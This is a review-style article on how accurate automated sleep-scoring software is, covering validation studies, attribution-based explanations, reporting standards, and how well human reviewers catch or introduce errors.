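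Software does better when the labels it is tested on resemble those it was trained on, because it has learned the scorers' habits. In *CAISR*, the original paper on the system, Nasiri, Ganglberger and colleagues (2025) tested it on 98 recordings from a Boston hospital where many of them work. Three technicians had scored each recording, and at first CAISR did worse than they did. The researchers then adjusted it on half of the recordings, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. Performance rose by 2 to 5 percent, enough to overtake the technicians. CAISR's kappa for sleep stages was about 0.18 higher than U-Sleep's on the Boston recordings, but only about 0.04 higher on 100 recordings from Stanford, where the researchers made no such adjustment. The adjustment can explain only part of why CAISR's lead was larger in Boston. Nasiri and colleagues ask whether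 software should copy the scoring habits of one laboratory.

Whether CAISR or the technicians scored limb movements more accurately depended on the reference labels. CAISR's agreement with technicians at the two hospitals was between 0.40 and 0.52, while the Boston technicians' agreement with one another was 0.87. Members of the research team then relabeled the Boston recordings in several rounds to produce what they call platinum labels. CAISR's agreement with these labels was 0.89, and the technicians' was 0.41. Nasiri and colleagues conclude that the technicians shared systematic errors, often missing movements or misplacing their boundaries. They may be right, since people who work in the same laboratory can easily learn the same shortcuts. However, the team that built CAISR also wrote the labels that favored it, and people with no stake in the software would need to repeat the relabeling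 before anyone relied on the result.

### Breathing events and commercial products

Nasiri and colleagues describe CAISR as performing at or above the level of human experts on every task, but their own results for breathing events at Stanford don't support this. CAISR agreed with the technicians less than the technicians agreed with one another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. It fell short even by a lenient criterion, which counted any overlap between the intervals as evidence that CAISR was no worse than a person. With only about a hundred patients, intervals are wide and overlap easily. A stricter test would have set in advance the largest shortfall a clinic could accept.

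The shortfall also affected the AHI. The ICC between CAISR and the experts was about 0.95 in Boston but 0.8 at Stanford, where CAISR was comparable to one of the three technicians and worse than the other two.

Clinics mostly use commercial programs, so hospital staff's tests of those programs are more relevant to clinicians than developers' tests of research systems. In *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children*, Boira, Esteban and colleagues (2025) tested Philips's program on 75 children at a hospital in Alicante. Three lung specialists scored every recording without seeing the software's result or one another's. The correlation for the breathing index averaged 0.93 between pairs of specialists and 0.92 between a specialist and Somnolyzer. Differences between the software and the specialists affected the diagnosis of only two children.

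This is a good result, although the overall index doesn't show some disagreement about its parts. For hypopneas alone, the ICC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 between specialists and from 0.36 to 0.68 between a specialist and the software. Somnolyzer did no worse than the specialists, but a child's hypopnea count depended a good deal on who or what scored the study.

The largest of these evaluations of a commercial product had less encouraging results. *Agreement between automated and manual scoring of level 3 home sleep apnea* (Khadadah, Alanazi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,026 home tests at a hospital in Kuwait. These tests record breathing and oxygen but no EEG, so their index is events per hour of recording. An experienced technologist scored each test without seeing the automatic result. The technologist found an average of 29.7 events per hour, while the device's own software found 23.5.

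Most of that gap came from hypopneas. The technologist found 17.8 per hour and the software found 12.4. Apneas differed by only 1.6 per hour, and the average rate of oxygen drops hardly differed. The software seems to have detected the falls in oxygen but often failed to match them to a shallow drop in airflow. These results apply to one device and one scorer and can't be generalized to full polysomnography, where programs have more signals to work with.

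### A good correlation and the wrong severity class

In the Kuwaiti study, the correlation between the software's index and the technologist's was 0.78, which Khadadah and colleagues call strong, but the two put only 61.4 percent of patients in the same severity class. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and is unaffected by any constant gap between them.

A program's event counts can correlate perfectly with a technologist's and still put patients in the wrong severity class. Suppose a program always finds two-thirds of the events that a technologist finds. For three patients with 6, 21 and 36 events per hour by the technologist's count, it reports 4, 14 and 24. The correlation is 1, but the program classifies the first patient as having no apnea instead of mild apnea, the second as mild instead of moderate, and the third as moderate instead of severe.

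The real software was less regular than that. To describe the spread of the differences, Khadadah and colleagues calculated limits of agreement, the range within which about 95 percent of individual differences should fall:

limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The mean difference was 6.2 events per hour and the standard deviation was 15.7, so the 95% limits of agreement run from about 25 events per hour too many to 37 too few. That span is wider than the 30 events per hour that separate no apnea from severe apnea.

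When the software and the technologist put a patient in different severity classes, the software's rating was lower 78 percent of the time. It rated about three patients in ten as having milder disease than the technologist had found, and it underrated 45 percent of those the technologist had classed as moderate. With the average shortfall, a patient with 20 events per hour would score 13.8, below the cut-off for CPAP.

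Some of the disagreement may be due to the technologist, since human scorers often differ on the class too. But ordinary disagreement between careful scorers should make the software's result sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the technologist's. A consistent shortfall suggests that the software applies a stricter standard than the technologist, or that the technologist was unusually generous. With only one human scorer, there is no way to tell which.

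Mild and moderate apnea are the hardest classes to identify. Boira and colleagues summarize earlier tests of Somnolyzer, including one by Gomes and colleagues in which the software's AHI had a correlation of 0.98 with manual scoring. In that study, the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.93 for severe apnea but only 0.70 for mild and 0.73 for moderate. In another of these tests, by Punjabi and colleagues, the correlation was 0.93, and the software's average AHI differed from the manual one by about 2.5 events per hour, which is more than enough to move our patient across the cut-off of 15.

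### Where researchers have measured a drop

Software does worst on N1. Dei Rossi and colleagues tested SOMNUS on seven datasets it had not been trained on, and its average F1 was 0.90 for REM, 0.88 for wake, 0.86 for N2, 0.72 for N3 and 0.46 for N1. Human scorers also have trouble with N1. In the recordings of apnea patients that five people scored, the scorers' average F1 for N1 against the consensus was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for SOMNUS.

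Accuracy on deep sleep (N3) is less predictable. The average F1 for N3 was 0.90 in one collection of children's recordings and 0.36 in one of adults' recordings, even though SOMNUS had been trained on other recordings from both. Middle-aged and older adults often have little deep sleep, so a few disputed epochs can lower the score a lot.

Staging errors also affect total sleep time. Dei Rossi and colleagues analyzed 6,633 recordings from a hospital in Bern. For their baseline, a 50-year-old woman with no breathing events or leg movements, the networks underestimated total sleep time by 8 to 10 minutes and deep sleep by 10 to 30 minutes, and overestimated N2 by 23 to 43 minutes. They underestimated total sleep time more in men and in people with more severe apnea. Missing nine minutes of event-free sleep would move our patient into the moderate range.

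In Bern, staging accuracy was lower in children and the elderly, partly because children's EEG looks different and has its own scoring rules. Boira and colleagues found that Somnolyzer agreed less with the specialists on the amount of N1 and N2 in children under 12, and least in those under six. Age alone does not fully explain how accuracy varies among children, since SOMNUS did better in the younger of two collections. Its average F1 across the five stages was 0.84 in the collection with a mean age of 6.6 and 0.76 in the one with a mean age of 8.8. Errors in scoring breathing events also matter more in children, because a difference of a few events per hour can change the severity category. Boira's team counted five events per hour as moderate apnea and more than ten as severe.

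Leger and colleagues describe a comparison in which two experts and one algorithm scored the sleep of 20 healthy volunteers aged about 61. Agreement between any two of the three scorers ranged from 67 to 78 percent, which is low for people with no illness.

CAISR's agreement with experts on breathing events rose with age. Nasiri and colleagues call the effect small, but their figure for Stanford is an increase in kappa of 0.005 per year of age. That is a difference of about 0.2 between a patient of 25 and one of 65, which is large. Younger patients may have fewer events, which tends to lower kappa. Even if that explains the difference, the lower agreement still matters for a young patient with borderline apnea.

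Automated scoring is also less accurate when sleep is unusual. Dei Rossi and colleagues tested SOMNUS on 24 datasets, and it did worst on one that included people with narcolepsy, with an average F1 of 0.69 across the five stages and only 0.31 for N1. In the Bern recordings, accuracy also fell as breathing events and leg movements became more frequent. Combining several networks improved average performance but did not remove these differences between patient groups.

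How well automated scoring handles unfamiliar recordings depends mostly on how varied its training data were. An EEG-only network that Dei Rossi and colleagues trained on a single large American study did well on recordings from that study and badly on almost all others. SOMNUS, which had much broader training, averaged 0.78 on the collections it had trained on and 0.76 on the others. A fairer test is to compare it directly with U-Sleep on four collections that U-Sleep had trained on and SOMNUS had not. SOMNUS scored 0.06 and 0.04 lower on two of them, and 0.01 and 0.02 higher on the other two. A clinic buying software therefore has good reason to ask whose recordings it was trained on, and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence of how the software will perform at another.

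### Failures that are suspected but not yet measured

Those collections differ in their patients and scorers as well as their amplifiers and electrodes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of equipment. A laboratory that changes its recording system can't use these figures to predict whether or how much its software's accuracy will change.

Poor signals are the most obvious worry, and the tests described here largely avoided them. Tripathi and colleagues note that the AASM's test recordings are unusually clean. Khadadah and colleagues accepted only home tests with at least four hours of recording and valid airflow and oxygen signals at least 95 percent of the time, and Boira and colleagues also required high-quality recordings. If our patient's nasal sensor slipped during the night, a program might mistake the flat airflow trace for an apnea or miss real events until the sensor was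 back in place. Khadadah and colleagues expect worse results on poor recordings, but they excluded the recordings that could have tested this.

Medication is another plausible cause of error. Some sedatives add fast activity to the EEG, and many antidepressants reduce REM sleep. Nasiri and colleagues tested whether age, sex, sleepiness and several groups of diagnoses affected CAISR's accuracy, but they didn't test medication, so their results can't confirm or rule out an effect.

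There are hints that automated scoring is less accurate in patients with degenerative brain disease, but no firm figure. Leger and colleagues explain that in some of these patients the usual features of non-REM sleep are so degraded that researchers have proposed calling it "undifferentiated". Human scorers also have difficulty. In a study of 15 people with Parkinson's disease, four scorers at first agreed on 83 percent of epochs, and reached 97 percent only after reviewing the disputed ones again. At Stanford, CAISR's kappa for arousals was about 0.10 lower in patients with neurodegenerative disorders, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Nasiri and colleagues corrected for making 78 such comparisons. Only about 15 of the Stanford patients had such a disorder, too few to show whether the software is safe for them.

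The evidence on sex and race is similarly thin. At Stanford, CAISR agreed with experts on breathing events somewhat less often for women than for men. In Bern, the networks staged men's sleep less accurately than women's, but the men were older and had more apnea, which accounted for much of the gap. In a University of Pennsylvania group, CAISR's staging agreed with experts more closely for Black patients than for White patients, but that group consisted of 69 women aged about 51. The Boston and Stanford groups each included about four patients recorded as Black, and the researchers had no record of race for 61 percent of the Boston patients.

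## What can a clinician not see, and do explanations help?

The clinician who signs our patient's report can still see his brain waves, airflow and oxygen level on her screen, and she can rescore any part of the night herself. But she can't see the software's reasons for choosing a particular label, which is why people often call scoring software a black box. She may not know which recordings its makers trained and tested it on, or which version and thresholds the laboratory uses. In the finished study, she may also be unable to tell the software's labels from a person's. The explanations that researchers are now testing deal mainly with the reasons for a label.

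### What the traces can and can't settle

Suppose the software marks an arousal at 11:42 p.m. The clinician can look at the EEG and judge whether its frequency shifted for at least three seconds after ten seconds of stable sleep. If it did, the label is correct, whatever the network based it on. If it didn't, she can delete the label. But the traces don't show whether the network responded to the EEG or to something that often accompanies an arousal, such as a jump in the pulse. This matters for the labels she doesn't check, because a network that depends on the pulse could make errors all night in a patient with a pacemaker, and checking three or four arousals might not reveal the problem.

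The traces don't show a clinician how the product was developed and tested, and published research often leaves this out too. In *Beyond Algorithms*, an editorial from February 2026, BaHammam and Almarshad report that fewer than 1 percent of studies of AI in sleep medicine include rigorous testing on independent data. In over 90 percent, the training data and source code are not public. Authors routinely omit the version of the algorithm, how they cleaned the signals and the lowest signal quality the algorithm can handle. These figures describe research papers, and a company may give its customers either more or less information.

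A laboratory can partly work around this problem without the company's help. A technologist can score a few dozen of the laboratory's own overnight recordings without seeing the software's labels, then compare the two sets of labels. This tests the version and thresholds the laboratory uses, on its own patients, but the laboratory would have to repeat the test after an update.

When people review only part of a night, readers can easily lose track of where each label came from. *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* (Holm, Jouan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stages the night but leaves gaps in the hypnogram wherever the stage is doubtful. Three technologists filled only the gaps. The finished hypnogram showed an ordinary stage for every epoch, so a physician reading it couldn't tell whether a technologist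 had chosen an N2 label or nobody had checked it. How much of the night a person examined depended on another hidden threshold, which the developers had lowered because the original setting left too many gaps.

Rejected suggestions are even harder to trace. In the program that Kraft and colleagues built, scorers accepted the suggested arousals they agreed with and could ignore the others. The finished scoring therefore didn't show whether an expert had rejected a suggestion or never noticed it. A laboratory that keeps the software's original output can find the labels that somebody changed, but it can't tell whether anyone examined the unchanged ones unless the program records that too.

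### How an attribution method picks out part of a trace

Feature attribution is a common way to explain a network's label. It takes one output, such as a high probability of arousal at 11:42, and divides the credit for it among the network's input values.

DeepLift, the method that Kraft and colleagues used, needs a reference recording to stand for the absence of anything interesting. It runs the network on the real recording and on the reference, and traces the difference between the two outputs back through the layers to the individual input values. Sandhu, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Sleep Stage Classification using Single-Channel Electroencephalogram*, use a simplified version in which the credit for each value is

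credit_i = (x_i − r_i) × (g_i + h_i) ÷ 2

where x_i is the signal's value at moment i and r_i is the reference value. The slope g_i measures how steeply the output rises as that value increases in the real recording, and h_i is the same slope in the reference. A value gets a lot of credit if it is far from the reference and the output is sensitive to it.

A hypothetical network takes two inputs, an EEG change of 3 units and a pulse rise of 2 units, and multiplies them to get 6. If both reference values are zero, the EEG gets 3 × (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3 of the credit and the pulse gets 2 × (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3. If the reference pulse is already raised by 2 units, the EEG gets 3 × (2 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6 and the pulse gets nothing, because it doesn't differ from the reference. The explanation now gives the EEG all the credit, even though the network and the patient are the same.

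GradientSHAP, one of the SHAP family of methods, averages over many references. It adds a little noise to the recording, picks a reference at random, picks a random point on the line between the two, and measures the slopes there. It repeats this many times and averages the slopes, weighting each by the distance between recording and reference. If our example used equal numbers of the two kinds of reference, the EEG would get 4.5 and the pulse 1.5. Integrated Gradients uses a single reference but measures the slopes at many evenly spaced points along the line. Its credits add up to almost exactly the difference between the model's outputs for the recording and the reference.

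The scorers in Kraft's study saw the result displayed on a picture of the 60 seconds around a suggested arousal. The picture showed the ten channels with the most credit, with dots on the parts of each trace where the credit exceeded a threshold. A dot on the pulse trace means, roughly, that the output would have been lower if the pulse at that moment had looked like the reference. It doesn't mean that the pulse is good evidence of an arousal in this patient.

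### Why the highlighting can mislead

An attribution describes the network's calculation, so it can look as clear for a false arousal as for a real one. Kraft and colleagues also displayed only positive attributions, so scorers could not see what counted against an arousal.

The choice of reference is also a problem, because it isn't obvious what an empty recording should look like. Kraft and colleagues used random noise. They conceded that this might distort the explanations for some channels, but added that any distortion would let them see whether the scorers noticed. Sandhu and colleagues used a flat line at zero, but their rescaling of the signals meant that zero represented the sleeper's average EEG level rather than the absence of a signal.

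Different methods can also give different explanations of the same label. Kraft and colleagues compared DeepLift with GradientSHAP on one randomly chosen arousal. Both methods ranked the channels in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), but within most channels they agreed only weakly on which moments mattered. A clinician could put some trust in the list of channels, but the exact position of the dots depended heavily on the method.

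Across the recordings in the study, DeepLift gave the most credit to the abdominal belt, the pulse and the chest belt, none of which appears in the AASM's definition of an arousal. The network may have found arousals through breathing and pulse, since breathing events cause many of them. The noise reference may instead have distorted the credit, and DeepLift and GradientSHAP agreed least on the pulse. A clinician looking at the picture can't tell whether the network or the explanation is at fault.

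Sandhu and colleagues applied five attribution methods to a network that stages sleep from one EEG channel, and checked the explanations against the features that the scoring manual describes. For each epoch, they measured how closely the credit each method assigned to the signal rose and fell with the brain waves that scorers look for in that stage, such as slow waves in N3 and spindles in N2. In recordings from 20 healthy adults, Integrated Gradients matched best, with a rank correlation of 0.29 for N3, 0.20 for N2 and 0.09 for wake. DeepLift reached 0.12 for N3 and 0.14 for N2, and the widely used Grad-CAM stayed near zero. The paper ranks SHAP above DeepLift throughout, but in these recordings DeepLift did better in four of the five stages.

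Even the best of these matches is loose, and part of it may be an artifact, as Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the methods multiply by the size of the signal, and the comparison also uses the size of the waves, so a big wave raises both measures. But a weak match doesn't prove that the network is unsound. Its reported accuracy in healthy adults is about 87 percent, so it may be using helpful evidence that the manual doesn't mention.

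Their explanations also cover only the scores from before the program's last step, which adjusts each sleep stage to fit its neighbors. If that step changed an N1 to an N2, the explanation would not show why.

### Programs built on features that scorers recognize

A program that applies the manual's rules directly, as CAISR does for breathing events, needs no attribution method because the rule is the actual reason for the label. A clinician can measure the trace to check whether it meets the rule.

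A clinician could partly check Philips's Somnolyzer in the same way, because its neural network works from features such as spindles and slow waves. Suppose it listed one spindle and very few slow waves for one of our patient's disputed epochs. If the spindle turned out to be a burst of muscle activity, the clinician would have a specific reason to reject N2. She could make this check only if the product displayed the list, and she still wouldn't know how the network had weighed the spindle against everything else.

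The drawback is that a feature nobody programmed can't contribute to the label. This need not reduce accuracy much. In the Spanish test on children, Somnolyzer agreed with the specialists on the breathing index about as well as they agreed with one another. We can't tell from that test whether a network that learned its own features would have done better.

A clear explanation can still support a wrong score. If a nasal sensor slips and a rule-based program marks an apnea as a result, the program's stated reason will accurately describe the trace, even though the patient was breathing normally.

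### Eight scorers, with and without explanations

Kraft and colleagues tested whether explanations help professional sleep scorers. All eight participants had at least four years' experience, and most worked for companies that provide sleep diagnostics to hospitals and laboratories. Many other experts declined to take part, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise.

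Each participant marked arousals in recordings from four patients, up to 1 a.m., or about three hours of sleep per patient. For two patients, they scored by hand first and then reviewed the recording with the AI's suggestions. For the other two, they had the suggestions from the start. In each pair, only one patient's suggestions came with explanations, which consisted of attribution pictures, the network's confidence at every moment and the threshold that confidence had to exceed. The order of the four tasks was random.

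The researchers judged the results against two sets of labels. The clinic's labels came from routine care at the German hospital that supplied the recordings, where one clinician had scored each night's recording. The AI had also learned from this clinic's labels. The consensus labels combined the clinic's scoring with the participants' unaided scoring. A program grouped marks within about ten seconds of each other, estimated how reliable each scorer was, and kept the groups that were more likely than not to be real arousals.

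The two standards differed widely. In the two recordings that participants scored by hand, the clinic had marked 160 arousals and the consensus had 76, while the AI suggested 210. The table shows F1 scores for those recordings, with the explained and unexplained checks combined.

| | Against the clinic's labels | Against the consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after a check with the AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
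| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The AI helped scorers a good deal when their work was measured against the clinic's labels, but made no difference when it was measured against the consensus. Most likely, it drew them toward the habits of the clinic whose labels it was trained on. The check led each scorer to add, on average, about 13 arousals that were in the consensus and 34 that weren't. Scorers readily added suggested events but seldom removed their own. Only one of the eight deleted any events without explanations, and half deleted none even with them.

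The AI's measured performance also depended on the threshold. Kraft and colleagues had set it at 0.11 to catch as many arousals as possible. At 0.29, the AI's F1 against the consensus would have been 0.59, slightly above the scorers' average, instead of 0.51.

The study's main result is that explanations improved performance by about 30 percent when the AI served as a later check. This figure is based on the scorers' F1 divided by the AI's F1 on the same recording, using the clinic's labels.

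| When and how the AI helped | Scorers with AI, F1 | AI alone, F1 | Ratio | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later check, unexplained | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| Later check, explained | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |
| From the start, unexplained | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |
| From the start, explained | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |

The ratio for the later check rose by 30 percent, from 0.69 to 0.90, partly because the AI did worse on the patient whose suggestions came with explanations. The scorers' own F1 rose by only about 13 percent. When they had help from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations than without. Each row of the table represents a single patient, the same one for all eight scorers, so differences between the patients could account for any of these gaps, and changing the order of the tasks doesn't solve that problem.

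For the total count of arousals, which determines the arousal index, the timing of the suggestions mattered more than whether they were explained. Scorers who had unexplained suggestions from the start typically counted 43 percent fewer arousals than the clinic had labeled. With explained suggestions as a later check, they counted 14 percent fewer. If our patient had 100 arousals in 6.5 hours of sleep, those errors would lower the index from 15.4 to 8.8 and 13.2, respectively. Counts were significantly more accurate when suggestions came as a later check than when they were available from the start, but explanations made no significant difference. Neither kind of later check was significantly more accurate than the same scorers' counts by hand.

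Six of the eight nevertheless preferred having the AI's help from the start, and one of them mentioned greater confidence and speed. They rated the usefulness of explained suggestions at 9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for unexplained ones, and their trust at 8.8 compared with 7.3. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, slightly below their trust in the explained AI. All eight said that the explanations helped them check suggestions, and seven would use the system as it was or with minor changes. Four wanted a higher threshold, and some complained about losing time on false arousals.

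High trust was sometimes misplaced. One scorer said that the AI had marked 95 percent of arousals correctly, but only about a quarter of that scorer's final marks were real arousals according to the consensus. In the task that showed unexplained suggestions from the start, the same scorer looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes.

Kraft and colleagues conclude that explanations are a prerequisite for clinical adoption. The ratings in their study are reasonable evidence that scorers want explanations, at least on a first encounter. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because it comes from eight people and four recordings and covers only one style of explanation. The researchers also chose those recordings partly because the AI did fairly well on them.

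### Reasons or validation

Supporters of explanations argue that a clinician can't properly contest a label without knowing what it depended on. If she thinks the 11:42 arousal is false and the software gives it a high probability, that number alone doesn't help her resolve the disagreement. If she learns that the label depended mostly on a pulse sensor that was coming loose, she can reject it and be suspicious of other labels that depended on the same sensor. An explanation can also show that the software was right. One of Kraft's participants had overlooked periodic leg movements that the AI had detected, and accepted the arousal it had scored. Otify and Nabney (2026), in *Clinicians’ perspectives on machine learning for obstructive sleep apnoea detection*, add that the clinician is responsible for errors, so the system should show how it reached its result and how confident it is.

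The other side replies that thorough testing matters more than explanations. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing how it works, because trials showed that it does. An explanation of one label doesn't show how often such labels are right. In the Kuwaiti home tests, the software found about six fewer events per hour than the technologist did. Comparing the totals over many patients revealed this difference, which a clinician could have missed while studying plausible explanations for individual events.

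Kraft and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Panigutti and colleagues in which explanations could even make mistakes harder to detect, because of automation bias. They also cite a study of chest X-rays in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. None of these experiments involved sleep scoring, and other work in their review is more favorable. For example, radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the particular image than with ones that compared it with typical cases.

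For sleep scoring, validation should probably take priority over explanations. A clinician can already check a single stage or arousal against the traces, which she couldn't do with a program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. But she can't discover a consistent undercount that way. Validation gives only an average, however, and an individual patient may be an exception. Explanations are probably most useful when the software's label conflicts with what the clinician sees. Otify and Nabney describe an earlier study, outside sleep medicine, in which clinicians wanted explanations only when the output surprised them.

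Showing the software's confidence may be more practical than explaining every label, since clinicians don't have time to study 960 explanations. BaHammam and Almarshad cite work by Bechny and colleagues in which physicians could reach 90 percent agreement by reviewing only the most doubtful epochs. These made up about 26 percent of epochs in familiar data and up to 29 percent in unfamiliar data, which for our patient would be roughly 250 to 280 epochs. One of the three technologists in the study by Holm and colleagues asked for a confidence percentage for each doubtful prediction. Two of the three suspected that seeing a suggested stage had nudged them toward it.

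### What clinicians ask for, and what researchers should report

Otify and Nabney interviewed ten clinicians who work with sleep apnea patients, including specialists in respiratory medicine, sleep medicine and neurology. Most were content for the software to output an AHI, although one warned that the AHI can be deceptive and that measures of oxygen loss might be needed in future. They wanted a person with medical expertise to remain in charge. One was willing to use a machine learning system once the guidelines approved it.

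None of the clinicians quoted in the paper asks for an explanation of the network's scoring. The call for explainable AI rests mainly on how Otify and Nabney interpret a general wish for clarity and oversight. Ten volunteers can't represent the profession, and the main interview questions weren't directly about explanations. But the volunteers' answers suggest that official approval and human control matter to clinicians at least as much as understanding how the software works.

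In an editorial, BaHammam and Almarshad propose reporting standards that would give clinicians more of the information they need to judge a program. They argue that existing guidelines for medical AI, including TRIPOD-AI for prediction models and CONSORT-AI for randomized trials, don't cover problems specific to sleep, such as disagreement between scorers and the handling of noisy overnight signals.

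Under the proposal, researchers would report who scored the training data, how experienced those scorers were and how well they agreed. They would describe how they cleaned the signals and which epochs they excluded, because dropping bad epochs makes a program look more accurate than it will be in a clinic. They would also have to keep each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, not both. Otherwise the network could learn a patient's sleep patterns in training and then be tested on the same patient.

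Researchers would report accuracy for each sleep stage and patient group, and test the software on patients from other institutions with different scorers and equipment. They would compare the software with the range of agreement among human scorers instead of treating one scorer's labels as correct. They would also publish confidence scores and state which epochs a person must review, how long that takes and what happens when the software fails.

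BaHammam and Almarshad cite an assessment of 28 sleep and circadian research journals, whose transparency policies earned a median of 2.5 points out of 29. They want journals to require a checklist at submission, and an international working group to develop the full standards and test them in new studies. The proposal is not yet binding, and even if every journal adopted it, a company could still sell software without publishing a study. However, a laboratory could ask a vendor the checklist's questions before buying, and ask after each update which answers have changed.

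## How well do people catch the software's errors?

Even a laboratory with well-tested software relies on a person to notice when the software scores a particular night incorrectly. Experiments suggest that technologists catch most wrong sleep stages but also change a fair number of correct ones. Researchers know less about how well reviewers catch errors in breathing events, which matter more for diagnosing sleep apnea.

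### ScoreCraft: right and wrong suggestions

In the ScoreCraft experiment, Holm and colleagues asked 16 sleep technologists to stage one hour of sleep, or 120 epochs. The sleeper had worn ordinary laboratory electrodes and, at the same time, a simpler set that patients can apply at home. Each technologist staged both recordings twice, about a week apart, once without help and once with a suggested stage on half of the epochs.

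ScoreCraft took all its suggestions from one human technologist but marked half with a robot symbol, as coming from AI, and the rest with a scientist symbol, as human. Using a single source was meant to isolate the effect of the label. The study therefore tested how people respond to suggestions and did not measure how good any program is.

The researchers deliberately made a fifth of the suggestions wrong, using mix-ups that are common among scorers. They treated the majority vote from the participants' own unaided scoring of the laboratory recording as correct. The technologist who supplied the suggestions had sometimes disagreed with that majority, so more suggestions were wrong than planned, about 32 percent on the laboratory recording and 42 percent on the self-applied one. By comparison, CAISR disagreed with its expert panel on about 18 percent of epochs.

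The table shows how often the technologists chose the majority's stage.

| | Laboratory recording | Self-applied recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestion | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Correct suggestion | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Wrong suggestion | 82.1% | 74.2% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the laboratory recording and 7 on the self-applied one. Most participants had never scored a self-applied recording, and Holm and colleagues think the participants deferred to the suggestions because the signals were unfamiliar. That seems likely, and it is worrying because people need to be most careful with software when a recording is unusual.

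The table may exaggerate both how much the correct suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones hurt. Many of the wrong suggestions were for epochs where the original technologist had disagreed with the majority, and those epochs were probably hard to score anyway. Correct suggestions would have been more often for easy epochs.

On the self-applied recording, the technologists' accuracy over the whole session fell from 81.5 percent without suggestions to 78.3 percent with them. This drop is hard to explain, because the accuracy figures in the table average about 82 percent for the epochs that had suggestions. If both figures are right, the technologists did unusually badly on the other half of the epochs, which had no suggestions.

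The AI label made no significant difference to accuracy, but 16 people are too few to rule out an effect. For correct suggestions on the laboratory recording, the odds of a correct answer could have been from 22 percent lower to 90 percent higher with the robot symbol than with the scientist.

Holm and colleagues also estimate that suggestions could save 17 minutes on a night that takes two hours to score, based on the 0.3-second difference in scoring time between epochs with correct suggestions and epochs with wrong ones. On the laboratory recording, however, the technologists were slightly slower with suggestions than without them, at 2.0 seconds per epoch instead of 1.9.

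### Accepting errors and rejecting correct labels

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. A reviewer with this bias may keep a false arousal because the software marked it, or miss a real one because the software did not. The opposite mistake is to reject correct output. Algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to rely on a machine's output.

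Both mistakes occurred in ScoreCraft. When the suggestion was correct, the technologists chose a different stage about 9 percent of the time on the laboratory recording and 12 percent on the self-applied one. Because most of a program's labels are correct, even these small percentages can add up to many epochs.

Suppose the software gives the wrong stage to 150 of our patient's 960 epochs, and a technologist reviews them with the accuracy that ScoreCraft reports for laboratory recordings. She corrects about 123 of the wrong labels and leaves 27, but she also changes about 75 of the 810 correct labels to wrong ones. The final hypnogram has 102 errors, fewer than the software's 150 or the roughly 140 she would have made without the software. Almost three-quarters of those 102 errors are on epochs that the software had scored correctly.

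In an ordinary review, people would probably change fewer correct labels to wrong ones, and miss more of the software's errors, than the technologists in ScoreCraft did. Those technologists had to enter a stage for every epoch, whereas someone reviewing a finished hypnogram accepts a label simply by moving on. One scorer in the Kraft study worked in a similar way, looking only at the places the AI had marked.

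Some evidence about attention comes from colonoscopy, a very different task. Doctors inspect the bowel with a camera for polyps, growths that can become cancerous, while software draws boxes around suspicious spots. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while they used such software. A sleep technologist who waits for the software's marks might likewise stop searching the rest of the trace.

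A Norwegian trial may illustrate the opposite problem, aversion to the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. With the software on, inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 39.5 percent of examinations, up from 31.9 percent. Experienced doctors did not improve. The researchers suggest that experienced doctors may have been less willing to use the tool effectively, and report that its sound annoyed some doctors and its false alarms could be tiring. However, the trial did not measure aversion, and the experienced doctors may have had less to gain.

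### What a faster review might miss

The best figures on time come from a hospital in Singapore, where research assistants timed technologists working on sleep studies. According to *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system*, scoring a night by hand took an average of 70.7 minutes. With a commercial program, Neurobit PSG, scoring and review together took 32.1 minutes, of which the software needed 43 seconds. The hospital scorer called "expert 1" in the paper was a group of five technologists who shared the work. At least one author is affiliated with Neurobit.

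Saving 38.6 minutes per study would free about a quarter of a full-time post at a hospital with 750 patients a year. The technologists had instructions to review thoroughly, but 32.1 minutes is less than two seconds per epoch for sleep stages, breathing events and arousals combined. People may work more carefully when someone is timing them, so everyday reviews could be even quicker.

The researchers did not plant any errors, so the study can't show how many the technologists missed. But an outside technologist in the United States had independently scored the same 86 recordings, so the study does suggest which parts of the review were useful.

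The review did little to improve the sleep staging. The technologists changed 11.6 percent of the software's labels, most often from N2 to N1. Agreement with the hospital's own earlier scoring rose from 79.6 to 82.2 percent, while agreement with the outside technologist fell from 79.6 to 78.4 percent. The changes seem to have moved the hypnogram toward the hospital's scoring habits. On epochs where the hospital and the outside technologist had agreed, the review raised agreement with their shared label only from 89.4 to 89.8 percent.

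Reviewing events helped more, raising the ICC between the software's counts and the average of the two human scorings from 0.31 to 0.62 for hypopneas and from 0.46 to 0.89 for arousals. Some of this improvement is expected because the group that reviewed the events had also supplied one of the two human scorings. The ICC for the AHI barely changed (0.958 to 0.962), and the ICC for the index of oxygen drops fell from 0.986 to 0.934.

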